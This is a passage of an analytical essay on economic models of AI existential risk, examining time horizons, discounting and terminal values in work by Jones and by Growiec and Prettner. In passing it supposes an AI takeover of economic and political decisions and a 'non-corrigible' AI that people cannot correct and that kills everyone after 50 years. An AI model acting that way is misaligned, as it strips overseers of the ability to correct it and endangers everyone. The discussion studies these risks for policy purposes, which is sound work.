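Convergence can be slower than in this example, where it is quick partly because capital lasts only a decade. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) finds that, when interest rates are low, an investor's choices settle only if the horizon is very long. So even with capital in the model, a modeller needs to check how long the count has to be.

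### Survival has no turnpike

Counting more years increases the loss from extinction but has little effect on the loss from starting with less capital. In the small growth model, a society that starts with half as much capital as another saves the same share of its output and gradually catches up. The total advantage of starting with twice the capital equals a single 41% rise in one decade's consumption, and this total barely changes as more decades are counted. An extinct society never recovers, so each extra year counted increases the loss by as much as 7 units.

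This difference appears as a condition in *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021), which considers decisions that change the probabilities of moving between states. The condition is that, as the horizon grows, the value of adding one more period becomes the same in every starting state. If this condition doesn't hold, the turnpike property may fail.

With extinction as one of the states, the condition fails when there is no discounting. Another year is worth about 7 units if humanity is alive and nothing if it is extinct, and the difference never shrinks. One of the paper's theorems also assumes that the system can eventually get from any state to any other, which extinction rules out. But the condition is only sufficient, so its failure does not prove that the end date matters. The result could hold for other reasons, as it does in Jones's simple model. In the singularity case, ordinary growth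 catches up with AI, so the gain levels off while the loss keeps rising.

Discounting can restore something that looks like a turnpike. For the singularity at a 2% discount rate, the tolerated risk over H years is 1 + e^(−0.02H) times its value over an infinite horizon. It exceeds that value by 14% for a horizon of 100 years and by about 2% for 200 years, so early decisions become insensitive to a distant end date. This happens because discounting gives later years little weight, and the effect disappears as the discount rate approaches zero.

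The turnpike result therefore justifies truncation for choices that a surviving society can later correct, such as how much to save, but not for the decision to risk extinction. A model may contain both kinds of choice, and finding that its saving rates are stable would not be evidence that the tolerated risk is stable too.

In a long growth plan, a modeller can also assign almost any reasonable value to the final stock of capital without much effect on today's saving, whereas in a model of extinction the value assigned to surviving to the end date directly changes the tolerated risk. In the undiscounted century, the tolerated risk falls from 6.2% to 3.1% if survival to year 100 carries an extra value of 700 units with or without AI, as much as another century at the utility ceiling. If the extra value is nine times as large, the tolerated risk falls to 0.6%.

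## Counting the future without end

A model with no end date doesn't need a separate value for reaching year H, because it counts every later year directly. The values of those years must add up to a finite number, because the decision rule depends on the ratio of two totals, V(without) and V(with), which is undefined if both are infinite.

### When an endless total is finite

Suppose that consumption grows at rate g and the effective discount rate is r. With curvature γ, the part of yearly utility that depends on consumption is proportional to c^(1−γ), so it changes at the rate (1−γ)g. Discounting shrinks it at the rate r. Its discounted value after t years is therefore its starting value multiplied by

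e^(−[r − (1−γ)g]t).

These values have a finite sum only if they shrink over time, which requires

r > (1 − γ) × g.

The sum is then the starting value divided by r − (1−γ)g. Utility also contains a constant, whose discounted sum is finite only if r is above zero.

If γ is above 1, the right-hand side is negative, and any positive discount rate is enough. Any positive rate is also enough for log utility, which rises linearly over time while the discount weights shrink exponentially. If γ is below 1, faster growth requires heavier discounting. At γ = 0.7, the discount rate must exceed 30% of the growth rate, or about 0.5% for growth of 1.75% a year, 3% for growth of 10% and 9% for growth of 30%.

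A discount rate of zero gives an infinite total at every γ, as long as life stays worth living. Planners who weigh all generations equally and expect a stable population therefore face this problem with or without AI.

Because AI changes the growth rate, one future can have a finite value and the other an infinite one.

| Value without AI | Value with AI | What the decision rule gives |
|---|---|---|
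| Finite | Finite | A tolerated risk below 100% |
| Finite | Infinite | Any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable |
| Infinite | Infinite | No answer |
| Infinite | Finite, because extinction comes later | AI is never acceptable |

### Growiec and Prettner's two futures

All four cases occur in Growiec and Prettner's model, which compares a future in which AI takes over the main economic and political decisions with one in which people keep making them. If people stay in charge, human thinking remains a bottleneck because machines can't produce much without it. Growth then depends on technology that makes workers more productive, and continues at 1.75% a year. After a takeover, software does the thinking, and output can grow as fast as society adds computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner's main expectation for this case is growth of 20% to 30% a year, based on the past growth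 of computing power.

In the simplest gamble, the AI either shares human goals or kills everyone at once. The next table gives the highest tolerated probability of extinction when AI brings 30% growth. "TAI" is short for transformative AI, the paper's term.

| Curvature γ | 0.2% discounting | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | not defined | TAI | TAI | TAI |
| 1 (log) | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
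| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

The paper's central case, with γ = 1.5 and 3% discounting, has a tolerated risk of 0.28%. The text mistakenly gives 0.0028% at one point, but the paper's table has 0.0028 as a fraction, and both the later discussion and a recalculation from the model's formulas give 0.28%. The table also seems to contain an error. At γ = 1.5 and 1% discounting, it lists a tolerated risk of 0.17% for both 5% and 10% growth, but the formulas give 0.11% for 5% growth.

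Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their results support this only when utility has no ceiling. Under log utility, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerated risk from 45% to 88%. With γ = 1.5, which gives utility a ceiling, the same change lowers the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 0.08%.

The tolerated risks for γ above 1 are tiny more because of the model's starting level of consumption than because of its endless horizon. The table implies that the natural logarithm of today's consumption is about 10.76, so people today consume roughly 47,000 times the subsistence level. That number is close to an average American's yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at about one dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, people at today's level already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility.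 A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. Using Jones's value, with everything else unchanged, raises the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 16%, while stopping the count after a century raises it only to 0.29%.

### The cells without numbers

At γ = 0.7, most of the cells contain words instead of percentages. Growiec and Prettner state that the value of the future without AI is finite when the discount rate exceeds (1 − γ) times 1.75%, which is 0.525% here. The 0.2% column doesn't meet this condition. Both futures have infinite value there, and the authors mark the cells "not defined".

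At a discount rate of 1%, the future without AI has a finite value, but growth of even 5% makes the future with AI infinitely valuable. The label "TAI" means that the planner should go ahead at any risk below 100%. The third label, "no TAI", appears in the results for extinction at a later date, again at γ = 0.7 and 0.2% discounting. In those cells, the future with AI has a finite value because it ends, while the future without AI is infinitely valuable.

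The tolerated risk approaches the labels smoothly, although they look like sudden jumps. With γ = 0.7, 10% growth and a discount rate of exactly 3%, the cell is labeled "TAI". At 3.1%, the tolerated risk would be 96%.

### The same results with an end date

Under log utility, the tolerated risk without an end date is

tolerated risk = (g − g₀) / (r × log c₀ + g),

where g is growth with AI, g₀ is growth without it and c₀ is today's consumption relative to subsistence. An end date replaces the endless sums with sums up to year H. The next table does this for 30% growth.

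| Discount rate | Count stops after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 54% | 85% | 88% |
| 1% | 51% | 69% | 69% |
| 3% | 41% | 45% | 45% |
| 5% | 33% | 34% | 34% |

At a discount rate of 0.2%, extending the count from a century to an infinite horizon adds 34 percentage points to the tolerated risk, but nearly all of the increase comes within the first millennium. At 3%, the same extension adds only four points. The discount rate also matters much more over an infinite horizon, where the tolerated risk differs by 54 points between rates of 0.2% and 5%, compared with 21 points over a century.

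All of these horizons are long when growth is this fast. A century of 30% growth multiplies consumption by about ten trillion, and a millennium by about 10¹³⁰. In the model, people still gain as much from the last doubling of consumption as from the first.

With γ = 0.7, the planner tolerates very high risk even over a finite horizon. At a 1% discount rate, the tolerated risk is 100% over an infinite horizon (the "TAI" cell), 99.8% over a century and 94% over 50 years. Utility in this case grows at close to 9% a year, which far outweighs the 1% discount rate within a few decades. A finite horizon also gives the "not defined" cell a value, which is 99.8% for a century and approaches 100% as the horizon lengthens. A modeller who finds these answers absurd has to change the utility function, since shortening the horizon barely helps.

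### Extinction at a later date

Growiec and Prettner next suppose that extinction after an AI takeover is certain but comes T years later. Until then, people enjoy fast growth. The next table shows the smallest T at which the planner would still choose AI with 30% growth.

| Curvature γ | 0.2% discounting | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no TAI | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 (log) | 267 | 85 | 42 | 30 |
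| 1.5 | 3,567 | 613 | 196 | 118 |
| 2 | 6,551 | 1,186 | 379 | 225 |

In the central case, the planner accepts certain extinction if it is at least 196 years away. This is nearly the same result as the 0.28% risk for immediate extinction, expressed as a date. AI quickly brings utility close to its ceiling, and extinction in year T then destroys the share of total utility that comes after that year, e^(−0.03T). After 196 years this share is 0.28%, and losing it for certain lowers expected utility as much as a 0.28% chance of losing the whole future.

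If the model counted only the first 100 years, extinction in year 196 would register as no loss. The planner would choose AI even if everyone were certain to die in year 98, because the benefits of faster growth until then would make up for the two lost years. Counting 200 years moves the earliest acceptable extinction date from year 98 to year 175, and counting 300 years moves it to about year 194, almost the same as with no end date.

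The distortion is larger at low discount rates. With γ = 1.5 and 0.2% discounting, the earliest acceptable date is 3,567 years away if the count never ends and just under 100 years away if it stops after a century. Under log utility at the same rate, the date falls from 267 years away to 58. Stopping the count makes a log-utility planner more cautious about immediate extinction, lowering the tolerated risk from 88% to 54%, but much less cautious about delayed extinction, because it leaves out distant gains from growth in the first case and the loss from extinction itself in the second.

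The authors also combine the two dangers. An AI might start with good goals but be "non-corrigible", meaning that people cannot correct those goals if they later prove harmful. In the central case, with a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the planner tolerates a 1.2% chance that such an AI kills everyone after 50 years. This is more than four times the immediate risk the planner would tolerate, because discounting at 3% a year shrinks a loss 50 years away to 22% of its size. If the model counted only the first 50 years, the planner would ignore this danger.

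When the danger continues year after year, the planner's choice depends on whether the yearly extinction risk has an upper limit. If the risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in the central case never chooses AI. If it levels off, the planner chooses AI only when the long-run risk is at most about 0.009% a year, or one in 11,000. A continuing risk acts like a higher discount rate that applies only to the future with AI.

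### Longer lives and the edge of an infinite total

In the models so far, AI only makes people richer. In Jones's second model, AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2 and the baseline discount rate, this raises the tolerated risk from 7% to 30% for a singularity and from 5% to 29% for 10% growth. The ceiling on yearly utility doesn't limit the gain from longer lives, because they add years instead of making each year better.

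Deaths are part of the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, so halving the death rate, m, lowers the effective rate from 2% to 1.5%. For a singularity with γ = 2,

V(without) = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

V(with) = 7/0.015 = 467.

The tolerated risk is 1 − 325/467, or 30%.

Jones then gives the future more weight by lowering ρ − b (pure time preference minus the birth rate) from 1% to −0.45%, a figure chosen to keep all the totals finite. If AI halves mortality, the effective rate is ρ − b + 0.5%, so the value of the future with AI is finite only if ρ − b is above −0.5%. At −0.45%, the effective rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The total is about 1,234 without AI and 14,000 with it, and the tolerated risk is 91%. If AI did not affect mortality, the tolerated risk would be 3% at the same setting.

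Jones concludes that caring more about the future can justify taking very large risks, provided that AI lengthens lives. But the 91% depends heavily on the value of ρ − b, which was chosen to keep the total finite. The tolerated risk would be 52% if ρ − b were zero, 84% at −0.4% and 98% at −0.49%. At −0.5%, the total becomes infinite and any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable.

The next table recalculates both cases with end dates.

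| Count stops after | ρ − b = 1% | ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 23% | 26% |
| 1,000 years | 30% | 78% |
| Never | 30% | 91% |

Over a century, less discounting raises the tolerated risk by only three percentage points, compared with 61 over an infinite horizon. Most of Jones's result therefore comes from the years after the first century, when the population with AI becomes much larger than the population without it. Both have the same birth rate, but AI lowers the death rate, so the population with AI grows half a percentage point a year faster. It is 1.65 times as large as the other after 100 years and about 150 times as large after 1,000.

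The −0.45% fits different combinations of birth rate and pure time preference. If pure time preference is zero, the birth rate is 0.45% a year, and without AI the human population halves every 126 years. With AI, it halves about every 1,400 years. If the birth rate is instead 1%, matching today's death rate, pure time preference is 0.55%, and AI turns a stable population into one that grows forever. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, but few people would regard them as the same choice.

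The result also requires that the birth rate stay the same when the death rate falls. If both fell by half a percentage point, the effective discount rate would remain at 0.55%, and the tolerated risk would return to 3%. In a separate paper on impatience, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that human reproduction can make up for individual deaths, partly or fully, but not for extinction. On that view, a planner who cares about humanity as a whole shouldn't treat individual death and extinction as interchangeable parts of one discount rate.

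Jones anticipates the objection about endless population growth with an example in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling the length of life eventually doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. An end date lowers this limit moderately. If lifespans rise from 100 to 200 years, including for people already alive, the population takes a century to double, and the tolerated risk is 33% over 100 years and 49% over 1,000. The tolerated risk levels off without any discounting because the larger population is never more than twice the smaller one.

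### What the published version changed

Jones published the article in 2024 with a different treatment of discounting. As Houlden describes it, Jones's revised model uses one rate for how individuals discount their own later years and another for how society weighs later generations. It first calculates the value of each person's life, then adds up those values for everyone born at each date.

If people discount their own future at 1% a year and face a 1% yearly chance of death, a life at the utility ceiling is worth 7/0.02, or 350 units. If AI halves the death rate, it is worth 7/0.015, or about 467. A life without AI is worth three quarters as much as a life with it, so the tolerated risk is 25%. The social discount rate doesn't affect this result as long as AI doesn't change the number of births, because each generation then gets the same weight in both futures. This calculation leaves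 out the gain in consumption, which fades for later generations because ordinary growth would have made them rich anyway.

In slides from July 2025, Jones summarises the finding as a tolerated risk of 25% in exchange for halving mortality, even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The earlier claim that a low discount rate can justify risks above 90% therefore does not hold in the revised model.

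The horizon also has little influence in the revised model. With γ = 2, no social discounting and a singularity, the tolerated risk is about 27% if only people born in the next century count and 25% if all future generations do. The difference between 91% and 25% comes from how the two versions treat population. In the working paper, lower mortality keeps increasing the population relative to the future without AI, whereas in the revised model it raises the value of each life by a fixed proportion.

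If individuals did not discount their own later years, the revised formula would give 50%, the same as Jones's example with a fixed length of life. The choice of individual discount rate therefore changes the result by 25 percentage points here, far more than the choice of horizon does.

### Ranking futures with infinite totals

Growiec and Prettner point out that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value and is better than any future that ends. This is enough to rank certain survival above certain extinction, but not to compare gambles, because even a 1% chance of an infinite total has infinite expected value. Economists have developed several ways to compare such futures without dividing one infinity by another.

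The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and others developed in the 1960s, compares running totals. One future is better than another if its total moves ahead at some date and stays ahead at every later date. For Jones's singularity with γ = 2, no discounting and no change in mortality, the expected total up to a distant year H exceeds the total without AI by about

50 − 7 × risk × H.

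The 50 units are the whole benefit of becoming rich at once instead of gradually, and they equal about seven years of life at the utility ceiling. The second term is the expected loss from extinction, which grows every year and eventually exceeds 50 at any positive risk. The criterion therefore rejects every such risk, as Jones's formula does when the discount rate approaches zero.

Frank Ramsey avoided infinite totals in 1928 by adding up how far each year falls short of the best attainable utility, which he called bliss. In this example, the shortfall without AI adds up to 50 units, while the shortfall after extinction is infinite, so no positive risk of extinction is acceptable under Ramsey's method either.

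Under log utility, with Growiec and Prettner's growth rates of 30% and 1.75% and no discounting, the running totals with and without AI both eventually rise with the square of time, in proportion to their growth rates. The highest risk tolerated under overtaking is therefore 1 − 1.75/30, or 94%. In the "not defined" cells at γ = 0.7, the total with AI grows exponentially faster than the total without it, so any risk below 100% is acceptable. Overtaking fills in these cells, but its answers depend entirely on which total grows faster in the very distant future, so a benefit confined to the next few centuries matters only when the totals are otherwise tied.

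In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Tjalling Koopmans considered what conditions a reasonable ranking of endless futures would meet, including continuity and stationarity. Continuity means that tiny changes in utility should not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Stationarity means that if two futures have the same first year, removing that year and moving everything else one year earlier should not change which is better. These and some further conditions imply that later utility gets less weight, and a stronger form of the conditions leads to the familiar discounted sum.

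A fixed end date violates stationarity. In a 100-year count, a difference between two futures in year 101 has no weight, but it gains weight if both futures are moved one year earlier. Koopmans's conditions therefore favour an endless count with discounting over a fixed end date. But they don't determine the discount rate, which strongly affects how much risk is tolerated when the count is endless. A planner who thinks morality requires treating all generations equally could also reject the conditions.

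In *An Axiomatic Approach to Sustainable Development* (1996), Graciela Chichilnisky objected to rankings that let either the present or the distant future decide everything. With any positive discount rate, events far enough away cannot reverse a clear preference based on earlier years. If only the long run counts, nothing that happens in the first thousand years matters. Chichilnisky's solution gives some weight to both:

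value = w × discounted average of yearly utility + (1 − w) × long-run utility,

where w is a weight between zero and one. The discounted average is the discounted total multiplied by the discount rate, which puts it on the same scale as one year's utility.

In the singularity example, long-run utility is 7 whether or not society adopts AI, because ordinary growth eventually reaches the same ceiling. AI improves only the first part of the formula, while extinction eliminates both parts. The tolerated extinction risk is therefore w times what it is under ordinary discounting. With 2% discounting and equal weight on the two parts, it falls from 7.1% to 3.6%. The criterion doesn't help with log utility, because long-run utility is then infinite.

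It also assumes that humanity can survive forever. If there is a constant background risk of extinction, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time, and so does expected long-run utility, with or without AI. The second part of the formula is then zero in both futures, and the tolerated risk is the same as under ordinary discounting with the background risk added to the discount rate.

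## Replacing the future with a single number

A terminal value avoids both a fixed end date and an infinite sum. Jones (2025) uses one to work out how much society should spend to make extinction from AI less likely.

### One decade and a lump sum

The model has a single period of about ten years, in which a typical person divides income between consumption and AI safety. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as the share of income spent on safety, x, rises. With income set at 1, the person chooses x to maximize

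u(1 − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

V is the terminal value, the utility of the rest of life after the decade, and β discounts it at about 1% a year. Formally V is an infinite sum of later utilities, but Jones estimates it from the $10 million that US policymakers pay to save a life, rather than adding up the terms. That amount equals about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the decade ends, so Jones lowers the 180 to 135, and discounting lowers it to about 122.

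This calculation has no time horizon because the value of a statistical life already covers a person's remaining years. Jones considers the $10 million figure conservative because it leaves out any extra wealth or longer life that AI might bring.

Spending a little more on safety costs u′(1 − x), the utility of the consumption given up. It also lowers the probability of losing βV. At the best level of spending, the two effects are equal:

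u′(1 − x) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

Jones rearranges this first-order condition into a rule of thumb:

x / (1 − x) = elasticity × risk × value of life.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a deliberately low elasticity of 0.01, a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years' consumption, the rule gives 1.8% of GDP. Jones reached the same 1.8% in slides from July 2025 with an elasticity of 0.1 and a 0.1% risk, so the individual inputs are only illustrations.

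The full calculation needs a formula for the risk. At baseline it is

δ(x) = 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10x).

Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Half of it is unavoidable, and spending one year's GDP (x = 0.1) halves the other half, which brings the total down to 0.75%. With curvature γ = 2, the first-order condition becomes

1 / (1 − x)² = 4.23 × 2^(−10x).

The first dollar spent on safety brings $4.23 in benefits. Each further dollar buys less safety and gives up more utility, until the gain from another dollar equals the loss when x is 15.8%. At that level of spending, the risk of extinction is 0.67%.

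### Spending across the range of inputs

Jones changes one input at a time and finds that the best level of spending stays above 5% of GDP. The table lists most of these cases.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
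| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |

Spending is lower both when safety work is very ineffective, because it reduces risk only slightly, and when it is very effective, because a small budget removes most of the avoidable risk.

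Jones also runs 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The extinction risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the avoidable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. These zero-spending runs are the main reason the average is only about half the baseline figure, even though most inputs are centered on their baseline values.

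### Matching years to decades

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Jones values the complete removal of a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, a little more than one year's GDP. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5% to 10% of income a year. Yet in the model people give up 15.8% of GDP for ten years, more than a year and a half of output, to remove only a third of the risk.

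The conflict comes from a mismatch of units. Spending is a share of the whole decade's output, and a footnote accordingly sets one year's GDP at x = 1/10. The value of life, however, stays in single years of consumption. Measured in decades, like the spending, the 135 would be 13.5. Using one unit for both divides the benefit by ten:

1 / (1 − x)² = 0.423 × 2^(−10x).

The first dollar now returns 42 cents, and later dollars return less, so the best level of spending is zero. Reading the 15.8% as a share of one year's GDP gives the same answer, because it cuts both the cost and the amount of safety work by a factor of ten.

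A check in dollars leads to the same conclusion. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes a baseline in which spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. For someone whose remaining life is worth $7.5 million, that reduction is worth $18,750, which is less than a year's GDP per person, about $86,000.

This correction is a new calculation based on the March 2025 version of the paper, and the August slides use the same calibration. It reduces recommended spending to zero in every case in the table, although the case in which spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk comes close to breaking even. Recommended spending would be zero in roughly 85% of the simulations, up from 33%.

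*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The same limit holds for the avoidable loss in Jones's risk formula. At baseline, that loss is 0.5% of 122 years' consumption, or 0.61 years' consumption. With consistent units, the best level of spending over ten years therefore cannot exceed 2.2% of GDP a year at baseline, however effective safety work is.

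Even after the correction, the value of present lives alone can justify large spending if the risk is higher. Dividing the benefit by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the published 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk, and 8.3% for a 5% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

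The published chapter's abstract, however, starts from a 1% risk. Jones concludes there that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even when future generations are given no value. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports the same recommendation, which comes to more than $310 billion a year.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes the smaller claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Over a decade this would cost each American about $3,000. At $7.5 million a life, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.96%. The baseline formula implies a reduction of only 0.01 points. The claim could still be right if the first safety projects are several times as effective as the formula assumes, which is plausible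 for a field where spending is low.

### Adding future generations

The baseline gives no weight to people born later. To include them, Jones adds a second lump to the terminal value:

value of later generations = N_F × V_F.

N_F is the effective number of future people, relative to today's population, and V_F is the average value of one of their lives. Jones sets N_F at 1, which makes the effective number of future people equal to the number alive now. V_F is twice V, the value of a present life, because V covers only the remaining years of a 40-year-old, while V_F covers a whole life from birth.

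Adding the lump takes one extra term, but Jones acknowledges that choosing the lump's size "obviously introduces complicated philosophical issues". Jones calls N_F = 1 a quite limited degree of altruism and doesn't derive it from a view about future people.

Adding this lump raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones describes the change as equivalent to tripling the value of life, but an exact tripling would give 27.4%. The 29.5% comes from adding the full 360 years' consumption to the reduced figure of 135. That is defensible, since people born after the decade lose no years of life as it passes.

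The next table extends the calculation to larger lumps and repeats it with spending and benefits in the same units. The 15.8% and 29.5% figures are published, and the other results are new calculations from Jones's formulas.

| N_F | Value of surviving the decade, in years' consumption | Best spending, Jones's units | Best spending, consistent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 15.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 448 | 29.5% | 5% |
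| 10 | 3,378 | 49% | 27% |
| 100 | 32,680 | 68% | 49% |

In Jones's units, present lives alone justify heavy spending, and counting later generations justifies more. With consistent units and a 1% risk, society should spend money only if later generations count for enough, which means an N_F above a break-even point of a little over 0.5.

N_F also contains a choice of horizon and discount rate. Suppose that the population stays constant and people live for 80 years, so that each year's births equal one eightieth of the population. Then

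N_F = A(r,H) / 80,

where r is the rate at which later births lose weight. Without discounting, N_F = 1 covers the people born in the next 80 years, N_F = 10 covers 800 years and N_F = 100 covers 8,000. If the count never ends, N_F is about 0.6 at a 2% discount rate and about 6 at 0.2%. Moving from the higher rate to the lower one raises the best level of spending from 26% to 45% in Jones's units, and from about 1% to 22% with consistent units. An author who picks N_F directly still makes these choices, but readers can't see which combination of dates and discounting the number represents.

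Growiec and Prettner compare two endless futures instead of replacing the future with a single number. In one, AI is risky. In the other, it is certainly safe, but society gives up a fixed share of consumption every year. Even for risks of about 1%, their planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year. That figure measures willingness to pay for complete safety, not how much safety a given budget can buy. Their very high value for a year of life, which follows from the starting level of consumption, also raises the figure.

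### Why budgets respond less than yes-or-no decisions

Raising N_F from 0 to 100 multiplies the value of survival by almost 270 but raises the best level of spending, in Jones's units, only about fourfold, mainly because safety work has diminishing returns. Each additional 10% of GDP halves the remaining avoidable risk, which also halves the benefit of the next dollar. If the future becomes ten times as valuable, society should spend another 33% of GDP, enough for a little over three more halvings.

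The actual increase is smaller because consumption becomes scarcer as spending rises. With γ = 2, a person who has given up half of all income loses four times as much utility from giving up the next dollar as someone who has given up nothing. Spending therefore rises by only 19 percentage points between N_F = 10 and N_F = 100. The spending at N_F = 10 already removes almost all of the avoidable risk. It reduces the extinction risk to 0.52%, and raising N_F to 100 reduces it only to 0.50%.

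The decision whether to go ahead with AI has neither of these brakes. Suppose that AI would give people now alive a gain worth ten years' consumption. The tolerated risk is then

10 / (10 + value of survival).

For the four terminal values in the table, this gives tolerated risks of 7.6%, 2.2%, 0.3% and 0.03%. The tolerated risk is about 250 times lower with the largest value than with the smallest, because extinction destroys the whole value and no partial response can save some of it. An error in the terminal value that would change a safety budget moderately can therefore reverse a decision about adoption.

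The example assumes that only people now alive gain from AI. If AI improved later lives in the same proportion, the lump would cancel out, as the horizon does in Jones's simple model. For a yes-or-no decision, the author therefore has to specify how AI would affect the lives counted in the lump. Jones's spending model can omit this because it assumes that society develops AI in any case.

A budget can also be sensitive to N_F near the point where spending starts. With consistent units, going from N_F = 0 to N_F = 1 raises the budget from zero to 5% of GDP. The same effect is weaker in Jones's simulations, where adding the lump with N_F = 1 lowers the share of runs with no spending from 33% to 15% and raises average spending from 8.1% to 18.4%.

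What happens after the dangerous period can also determine which uses should give up computing power for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. A regulator wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe during a takeoff period of about 18 months, subject to limits on delay and on the services that customers lose.

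Extra safety research can use computing power taken from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period, and the loss from that delay depends on what customers would receive afterwards. In the baseline, taking it from customers loses less value if they would get more than 63.5% of the computing power after takeoff, and taking it from capability research loses less if their share would be smaller. The better source therefore depends on the assumed future, even though the catastrophe risk comes entirely from the takeoff period.

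Gan assumes the same future after the takeoff under every policy, because a model that assumed different futures could credit safety research with benefits that come from those assumptions. Jones's model has the same safeguard, since V doesn't depend on safety spending.

### What a lump sum leaves out

The economist Danial Lashkari discussed Jones's model at a conference in July 2025. The slides, Lashkari (2023), *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, are misdated by two years. Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions several assumptions behind its single terminal value.

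One assumption is that extinction is no worse than the separate deaths of everyone alive. Jones's baseline depends on this, because it multiplies the value of preventing one ordinary death by the number of people. A planner who also cared about the end of humanity would add something to that total, much as N_F × V_F does.

Lashkari also lists catastrophes that leave people alive, such as mass unemployment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of meaningful work. Jones's model has only two outcomes, extinction and survival with value V. Safety spending that prevented one of these disasters would raise the value of survival without changing its probability, so the benefit would not appear in the model.

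A further objection is that society makes the decision over time, learning about the danger as it develops AI. Spending now affects what society can know and do later. In the alternative Lashkari sketches, the continuation value depends on today's choices and on what people have learned. A fixed V leaves out the benefit of keeping options open, which could justify some early research even when its immediate effect on risk is small.

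Lashkari also raises ambiguity aversion, the tendency to plan for the worst when even the probabilities are uncertain. This could raise or lower spending. If only the size of the risk is uncertain, between 0% and 2%, a very cautious planner would assume 2% and spend 23.2% of GDP in Jones's units. If the uncertainty is about whether safety work succeeds, the same planner would assume it achieves nothing and spend nothing.

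Studies find that when income rises by 1%, the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5% to 1%. Lashkari also calculates that, in the framework of *The A.I. Dilemma*, this implies a γ between about 0.3 and 0.8, well below the 2 that Jones uses here. A lower γ has little effect on safety spending. With γ = 0.5, the baseline rises from 15.8% to about 19% in Jones's units and stays at zero with consistent units. The effect on the decision to adopt AI is much larger, because utility has no ceiling when γ is below 1.

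For comparison, Lashkari puts US spending on preventing climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of the national total, and all investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. Under Jones's baseline, the US would spend nearly 16 times as much on AI safety as it was investing in AI.

### The asteroid comparison

In *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on the chapter, Chevalier (2025) uses American spending on asteroid defense to examine whether governments act as if extinction were as costly as Jones assumes. Like AI safety, asteroid defense protects people far beyond the country that pays for it, and it guards against a danger that could kill everyone. In 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) hit a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

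NASA puts the chance of an impact that might end civilization at about 1 in 700,000 a year. The chance of a smaller impact that could destroy a city is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and roughly 2% of those would hit the United States. Chevalier adds the first risk to the US share of the second, gets 2.4 in a million a year, and guesses that the program has "permanently halved" that total.

Over Jones's ten-year period, the program then lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,100 lives in expectation among 340 million Americans. At a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, the government paid about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. If Jones's value of life were $0.75 million, the best level of spending in the original model would be zero, even without any change of units.

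The $0.75 million is probably too low, because the calculation treats an asteroid that destroys a city as if it killed everyone in the country. Counting only the larger asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still about a sixth of Jones's value. Chevalier notes that the figure would also be higher if DART did better than planners expected or if later monitoring costs belong in the total.

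A ten-year horizon is odd for a reduction that Chevalier considers permanent. Counting a century of benefits for the same $3 billion would lower the price per life to about $75,000. But the reduction depends on continued surveillance, and the program cost about $300 million in 2025. If spending continues at that rate, a century costs about $30 billion, and the price per life returns to roughly $0.75 million. A longer horizon therefore lowers the price per life only if maintaining the protection costs less than building it.

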